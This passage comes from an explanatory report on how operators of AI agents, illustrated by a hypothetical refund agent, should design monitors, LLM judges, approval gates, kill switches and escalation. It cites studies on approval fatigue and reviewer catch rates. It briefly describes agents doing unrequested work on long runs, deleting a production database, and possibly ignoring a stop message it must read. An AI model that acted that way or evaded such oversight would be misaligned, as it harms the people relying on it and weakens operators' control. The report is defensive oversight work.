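Agents also fail to ask because they don't notice that information is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 programming and database tasks. Annotators gave each task three to five gaps by removing a necessary detail, making it ambiguous or adding a contradiction. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered a question only if it was about one of the gaps.

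Four models released by early 2026 (GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) had three attempts at each task. They solved 86–91% of the database tasks when given all the information, but only 5–39% when they had to ask for the missing details. On the programming tasks, their success rate fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. Their questions covered 14–61% of the gaps in the database tasks and 24–36% in the programming tasks.

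Between 26% and 57% of the agents' questions were relevant. If a question costs $5 and an unfilled gap costs $100, asking is worthwhile if at least one question in 20 finds a gap, so by the cost rule these agents asked far too seldom. Questions would be relevant less often in ordinary work, because every benchmark task had several gaps, but the rate could fall to 5% before asking stopped being worthwhile.

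Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model with rewards for finding gaps and asking relevant questions. The model improved at both and completed more tasks, and the gains carried over between programming and database work. Better training could make agents' requests for help more useful, though not in cases like the refund involving half the rows.

### How often people step in

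Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that, in everyday use, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

Agents stopped, and users interrupted them, for reasons involving both infrastructure and the agent's behaviour. In the stops that Anthropic sampled, the agent needed missing credentials or access in 12% and offered a choice between approaches in 35%. Users provided missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and stepped in because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17%. Claude classified these reasons, and the data don't show whether the agent stopped at the right moments.

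*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a less favourable picture. In almost 18,000 coding sessions, collected from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs, agents rarely stopped to ask. The two findings can both be true, because an agent can stop more often than users interrupt it and still stop rarely.

In these sessions, users interrupted agents in 4.5% of turns but pushed back on the agent's output in 45.7%, typically with a correction or a report that something had failed. Most corrections therefore came after the agent had finished. Late correction often works for code, which a developer can revise before using it, but not for a refund that has already gone to the wrong account.

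Experienced Claude Code users approved every action automatically in over 40% of their sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They also interrupted more often (about 9% of turns, compared with 5%). Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving each step to watching for trouble.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most of them at Microsoft, who regularly used agents. The developers rarely watched an agent live and mostly reviewed its work afterwards. An unusually long running time or an unusually high number of turns often alerted them during a run. One developer said that after 30 minutes to an hour, the agent began doing things that nobody had asked for.

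These developers were in effect using an infrastructure trigger to detect a behavioural problem. When they acted on it, some found that redirecting the agent did not get it back on track and they had to restart it. The interviews took place in mid-2025, when the developers mostly gave agents small tasks. People may well watch even less of the much longer runs agents can now manage.

### What reviewers catch

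The cost rule needs one more term, because a reviewer may look at a bad run and approve it. If r is the share of errors that reviewers catch, an alert pays only when

precision > c_r / (r × c_e).

With perfect reviewers, the required precision in the refund example is 5%. If they catch half the errors, it rises to 10%, and the judge's precision of 9.6% is too low.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers used the coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

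At a catch rate of 13.6%, an alert in the refund example would need a precision of 37%. That catch rate is probably too low for someone who reviews flagged refunds, because an alert warns that something may be wrong, whereas most approval requests are routine. The testers also had no real projects at risk, and Anthropic was promoting the product that did better. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that people stop paying attention to constant requests, but points out that auto mode would still let 11% of the commands through.

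Approval rates in Claude Code also support the finding about inattention. Users approve 97% of requests to run individual actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Most individual actions are harmless, so a high approval rate is not a problem in itself, but the difference suggests that people engage more when they have a real choice to make.

In a survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the request did not make the effect clear. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but does not show what the script will do.

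Operators should be careful about treating past approvals as evidence that an agent deserves more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust.

Medicine has a longer record of how people respond to alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 clinicians received. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance also fell 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

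The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. The number and repetition of alerts therefore seem to matter more than overwork or the passage of time. The study is observational, and it does not measure missed errors, since ignoring a reminder is sometimes the right decision. It still gives operators a good reason to combine repeated alerts about the same fault. If a broken database affects 300 refunds, one alert that lists them is likely to get more attention than 300 separate ones.

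False alarms can therefore do more harm than wasting reviewers' time, because they may also make reviewers less likely to catch the next real error. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that their rule treats costs as known and fixed. An operator who sets a low threshold because reviews seem to take little effort may find that reviews become less effective as alerts increase.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest measuring attention directly by planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether reviewers find them. For example, if reviewers catch 8 of 10 planted refund errors, r is roughly 80% and the required precision is 6.25%, although ten errors give only a crude estimate. Missed errors could also show when a reviewer needs a break or a different task. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that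 employers could misuse the results to judge staff performance.

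## How should the two kinds of trigger be combined?

A sensible design runs fixed checks on every task, examines a task more closely after an error, and requires approval for irreversible actions even when every signal looks healthy. Content should be examined whether or not there is an error code, because some faults produce no error. The response should also depend on the signal, since a retry can fix a dropped connection but not an expired login.

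### Three designs on the refund agent

Operators can connect infrastructure and behavioural triggers in three main ways:

- **Independent triggers.** Both kinds run on every refund, and either can raise an alert by itself.
- **Error-gated checks.** The behavioural checks start only after an error.
- **Adaptive checks.** A basic set of behavioural checks runs on every refund, and an error makes them stricter, for example by adding an LLM judge or lowering an alarm threshold.

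Suppose the refund agent has two fixed checks. One compares the account number in the payment call with the one from the customer lookup, and the other compares the number of invoices with a count from the accounting ledger.

| Run | Independent | Error-gated | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout, and the agent gives up | Error alert | Error alert, then both checks | Error alert, then stricter checks |
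| Half the rows | Invoice count fails | No check runs | Invoice count fails |
| Wrong customer | Account check fails | No check runs | Account check fails |
| Unusual route, correct refund | Account check passes | No check runs | Account check passes |

The error-gated design misses the two bad refunds that produce no error. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor had this weakness and never started on most runs with truncated data.

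Gating still makes sense for a judge that raises many false alarms, if failures are concentrated in runs with errors. Suppose that, of 10,000 daily refunds, 500 contain an error and 100 are wrong. The table uses the rates Dubey measured for a judge and the same costs as before ($5 for a review and $100 for a wrong refund).

| Where the 100 bad runs are | Runs judged | True alerts | False alerts | Daily saving |
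|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 follow an error | 500 with an error | 27 | 23 | $2,500 |
| | 9,500 without | 27 | 491 | $150 |
| 10 follow an error | 500 with an error | 5 | 25 | $400 |
| | 9,500 without | 49 | 489 | $2,200 |

If half the bad runs follow an error, judging the other 9,500 runs saves barely more than the reviews cost, and the cost of the judge calls could easily turn that saving into a loss. If only a tenth of the bad runs follow an error, judging only the runs with errors gives up most of the benefit. An operator can't tell which case applies without examining some runs that raised no alarm.

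There is little reason to switch fixed checks off between errors, because they use almost no resources and Dubey's raised no false alarms in 127 healthy runs. The case for adaptive checks rests on this arithmetic and on the large drop in task scores that Iannillo and colleagues found when they injected faults, not on a direct trial of the design.

Another option is to merge all the signals into one score. Dubey tried this with two statistical monitors, the echo-state network and a Mahalanobis distance. Of 1,002 injected failures, both monitors detected 372, only the network detected 273, only the distance detected 57, and neither detected 300. A combined score had a slightly better average AUROC than either monitor (0.826 against 0.802 and 0.807). But it did not detect more failures than the better monitor on any of the eight datasets, and its detection rate was 14 percentage points lower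 on average.

Merging the triggers is a reasonable hedge when the operator doesn't know which monitor suits the agent. Otherwise, the operator should keep the triggers separate so that a clear signal from one isn't weakened by the others.

### A cheap monitor in front of a judge

A statistical score can trigger a judge, just as an error can. In Dubey's two-stage design, a statistical monitor scores every step, and the judge reads the run only when the score is high enough to justify a judge call.

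In a simulation using the optimistic rates that Dubey first assumed for the judge, the design used 8% of the calls needed to judge every step and kept 82% of the detections. With the judge's measured rates, it used 6% of the calls but kept only 43% of the detections (39 to 47% across five repetitions).

Part of the loss probably arises because a judge that reads every step has several chances to catch the same failure, whereas a judge that runs rarely may have only one. The simulation generated the monitor's input without running a language model, so the figure could be different for a real agent. The result is still a good reason to measure a judge's performance before designing a system around it.

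A two-stage design also misses any failure that either stage misses. The alternative is to alert when either the monitor or the judge flags a run. The next table combines their rates from the earlier refund example, assuming they make mistakes independently.

| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | Daily saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert if either flags the run | 79% | 21% | 3.6% | −$3,000 |
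| Alert only if both flag it | 30% | 0.9% | 25% | $2,400 |

Requiring both triggers to fire saves almost as much as using the judge alone ($2,600), and the judge reads only about 17% of the runs, but 70% of the bad refunds get through. The true detection rates could be further apart, because Dubey's judge and monitor were good at catching different failures. For costly errors, it is better to give each trigger its own alert for the failures it detects well.

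### Match the response to the signal

In the agents report that accompanies *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend escalating the response with the severity of the anomaly, from slowing the agent down, to pausing and isolating it, to shutting it off. They cite IBM's "containment ladder", which starts by limiting the rate of tool calls and ends with a kill switch. The response should also depend on the cause, which determines whether the agent can recover by itself.

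For the refund agent, the responses might be as follows:

| Signal | First response | When to call a person |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout on the invoice query | Retry, with longer waits | After three failed retries |
| Timeout on the payment | Find out whether the payment went through | If the records don't settle it |
| Expired login | Stop retrying | At once |
| Recomputed total doesn't match | Roll back and name the failed check | If the check fails again |
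| Same call repeated | End the run | When the run ends |
| Account numbers differ | Block the payment | At once |
| Average refund falls for days | Pause all payments | At once |

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a standard way to avoid paying a customer twice when retrying a payment that timed out. Before calling the payment service, the harness stores the intended payment under a unique identifier, which it sends with the call. If the agent's process dies before recording the result, its replacement finds the unfinished entry and repeats the call with the same identifier. The payment service recognises the identifier and returns the earlier result instead of paying again. If the service doesn't support this, someone has to compare the harness's records with the service's.

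Retries can also cause faults. In one of Wu's incidents, a helper written to retry failed operations returned an exit code that silently stopped twenty other scripts partway through.

When a fixed check fails, what the harness tells the agent makes a difference. In the rollback experiment on 55 failed runs, Dubey compared several ways of continuing:

| What the agent received after the rollback | Runs repaired |
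|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| A general instruction to check again | 36% |
| The check's finding, including values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

Naming the failed check was the only approach that clearly beat a plain second attempt after Dubey corrected for making five comparisons. Supplying values didn't help further, even though 26 of the 55 messages contained the correct total. A harness that knows which check failed may therefore be able to prompt a repair without knowing the right answer.

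Across all 120 runs, this repair raised task success from 52% to 73%. It broke no correct runs, because the checks had flagged none. A trigger with many false alarms would also send correct runs back for repair, and some might come out worse. Kaynar and colleagues saw this with Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave fewer correct answers when their monitor was on.

Dubey also connected automatic repair to the behavioural alarms in 25 live runs, five for each of five injected failures. Retrying fixed four of the five runs in which the agent had changed its goal. It didn't fix broken tools, because the agent received the same broken result again. For loops, the useful response was to stop early. A loop detector ended all five runs at step 10, when earlier they had continued to step 30. Five runs per failure are too few for reliable rates, but the pattern fits the causes, since another attempt can correct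 a bad choice by the model but not a permanent fault in a tool.

Rolling back a conversation doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Dubey's repairs happened before the agent delivered its answer, and in the refund example they would have to happen before the payment. Bengio and colleagues report that Google Cloud has proposed "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that an operator can reverse them together. That could work for database changes, but not for a confirmation email that the customer has already read.

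### Gate irreversible actions by consequence

An irreversible action needs approval even when every trigger is silent, because silence from an imperfect monitor is weak evidence. Suppose 1% of an agent's decisions are wrong, and Dubey's judge reads each one. Among the decisions it doesn't flag, the share that are wrong is

(0.01 × 0.452) / (0.01 × 0.452 + 0.99 × 0.948) ≈ 0.48%.

When the judge flags nothing, the risk falls by roughly half. If a wrong decision costs $100, the remaining expected loss is 48 cents, and a $5 review isn't worthwhile. If the agent is about to delete a database and a mistake would cost $100,000, the expected loss is about $480. The review would then pay for itself even if the reviewer caught only one error in 50.

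The call that deleted PocketOS's database returned no error, so an infrastructure trigger would not have fired on it. According to Bengio and colleagues, the framework for AI agents from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) lists four reasons to require human approval: high stakes, irreversibility, outlier behaviour, and boundaries set by the user. Only outlier behaviour depends on a monitor noticing something unusual. None of the four is a crash or a timeout, so an operator who followed the list would still need infrastructure triggers.

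Bengio and colleagues support relaxing these gates as an agent demonstrates reliability. Jarmak recommends doing so separately for each class of action, and keeping a minimum level of approval however well the agent performs. A thousand correct invoice queries are weak evidence that the agent will choose the right account for a payment, just as a thousand correct $50 refunds are weak evidence that it will handle a $50,000 refund correctly.

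The gate must also be able to block the action. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the agent carries on, from an effective gate, which makes the rejected action impossible to execute. The food-ordering agent that Zhang, Wang and Lei examined had only an advisory review, because its judge noted suspected bugs but could not fail a conversation.

Too many gates would bring back the inattentive approvals seen among Claude Code users. For the refund agent, it might be enough to require approval when the payment exceeds $500, the account is new, or the customer's refunds total more than $500 in a month. The last condition catches an agent that sends the same customer $400 four times.

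### What an agent may do while it waits

A pending review should stop the disputed action and anything that relies on it, but not necessarily the whole agent. While someone checks a $400 refund, the agent can gather evidence and draft the confirmation, but it shouldn't send the confirmation or record the refund as paid. It can also continue with other customers if the problem affects only this one. If the invoice database may be cutting off rows, every refund could be affected, so all payments should wait.

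The reviewer needs more than a yes-or-no choice. LangChain's software for building agents lets a person approve, edit or reject a tool call, and Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand the decision back to the person, who can change the call's parameters (Bengio and colleagues describe both). If a call contains the wrong account number, editing it is quicker than rejecting it and hoping that the agent corrects itself.

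A long wait creates two further risks. The facts may change, for example if the customer pays another invoice, so the harness should repeat its checks just before the payment. The reviewer may also pay the refund by hand while the agent still holds an approved payment call. For this kind of conflict, Jarmak describes giving each task a number that increases whenever responsibility for the task changes hands. The payment service rejects any call with an old number, even if the agent doesn't know that it has lost responsibility.

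The operator must also decide what happens if nobody answers. For an irreversible action, the safe default is usually not to proceed, but waiting can also do harm. Delaying a refund by a day does little harm, but waiting all night for permission to shut down a failing machine may do a lot.

### Test the triggers

A trigger that never fires may be broken, so operators need to test it by causing the failures it should detect. Such testing seems to be rare. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) cites a study of open-source agent projects in which only about 7 to 8% of tests covered requirements such as security, performance and resilience, and most of those covered security. The paper adds that agent frameworks rarely let developers inject faults, and that developers who inspect traces while debugging seldom turn what they find into automated tests.

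Tests should include faults that produce an error and faults that don't. For the refund agent, an engineer could make the invoice query time out, return 20 of 40 invoices with a success code, and swap two customers' account numbers. The engineer should then confirm that the right alert reaches the right person and that the payment stops. Killing the agent's process partway through a task is also a useful test. Jarmak's recovery tests cover five points in a task, including the gap between an external action and the record of its result. For the refund agent, the engineer could kill the process after the payment goes out but before it is recorded, then check that the replacement agent doesn't pay again.

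Wu applies the same idea to the checks themselves. Each new check has to fail at least once, when someone deliberately introduces the problem it should detect. This exposed the 67 checks that had run empty code for months. Their code was in a field with a different name from the one the system read, so the system ran nothing and recorded a pass. In another fault, the summary counted checks that failed but not checks that crashed, so it showed that everything was in order when some checks had not worked.

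Wu later injected 16 destructive scenarios into the live code repository. Ten repeated known incidents and six probed suspected blind spots. The checks caught all 16 only after Wu had added new checks in response to the first attempt. This result shows that the checks work for those 16 scenarios, but Wu's audit suggests that the next new kind of failure may well get past them.

To find failures that nobody has thought to inject, the operator has to review a random sample of the runs that raised no alarm. Suppose the fixed check catches 60 of the 100 bad refunds each day and leaves 40 among the other 9,940 runs. A sample of 300 would contain about one bad refund on average, and none about 30% of the time. Sampling 300 a day for ten days would turn up about 12, enough for a rough estimate of the detection rate. The reviews would cost $15,000, but few other methods reveal how much the triggers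 miss. The sample also shows whether bad runs tend to follow errors, which determines where a judge is worth using. The reviewers must check the ledger as well as the trace, or they will approve the same $200 refunds that the agent did.

Finally, an alert must travel by a route that the failing system can't take down. Wu gave alerts about the gateway a separate channel after the nine-hour outage, because the gateway also carried the assistant's messages. In another incident, a watchdog program crashed and stayed down for seven days because nothing monitored it. It now updates a file at regular intervals, and an independent job raises an alarm if the file goes too long without an update.

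The same principle applies to stopping an agent. Bengio and colleagues recommend shutdown controls that operate outside the agent's reasoning loop and monitoring that doesn't rely on the agent's own reports. An agent may ignore a stop message that it has to read and obey, but it can't use a revoked payment credential.

### What guidance and law require

Current guidance supports most of this design in principle but gives few numbers. Bengio and colleagues ask organisations that deploy agents to set intervention thresholds that suit their circumstances and risk tolerance, but don't recommend a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or a response time. They also describe the evidence behind their ten principles as uneven, with multi-agent systems among the least settled areas.

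A report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), is more explicit about the gaps. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops that included about 200 outside experts. It separates operational monitoring, which checks whether the infrastructure provides consistent service, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended. This is close to the division between infrastructure and behavioural triggers. The report lists logging across distributed infrastructure and detecting drift among the unsolved problems, and leaves open how to balance automated monitoring with human checks. It sets no requirements and describes best practices and validated methods as being at an early stage.

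The European Union's AI Act imposes duties, but those most relevant here don't yet apply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, explains that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products. Most of the Act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026.

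The refund agent would probably fall outside the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples of high-risk uses, such as recruitment, exam scoring, critical infrastructure and credit scoring, and refunds to business customers resemble none of them. An agent that decided whether to give a person a loan would very likely be covered, even if it used the same tools and monitors.

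Deployers of high-risk systems will have four duties that bear on escalation, as set out in European Commission's *Article 26*:

- They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- They must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions.
- If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.
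- They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where they control them.

Article 14 also requires that the people in charge be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar means, and to override or reverse its output.

These duties don't distinguish between a server error and strange behaviour, so a run of wrong payments could require suspension even if every server is working normally. Article 26 doesn't specify what the logs must contain, so a deployer that used OpenTelemetry's default settings could keep six months of records without the tool results needed to reconstruct a wrong decision.

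In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written for the original 2026 deadline, the privacy professionals' association IAPP warns companies against treating an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It asks for a named reviewer with authority to decide, the condition that triggers intervention, the escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. For the account check, that record could state that a mismatch blocks the payment and alerts a named accounts clerk, with a deputy taking over after an hour. It could also give the date someone last tested the alert by swapping two account numbers.
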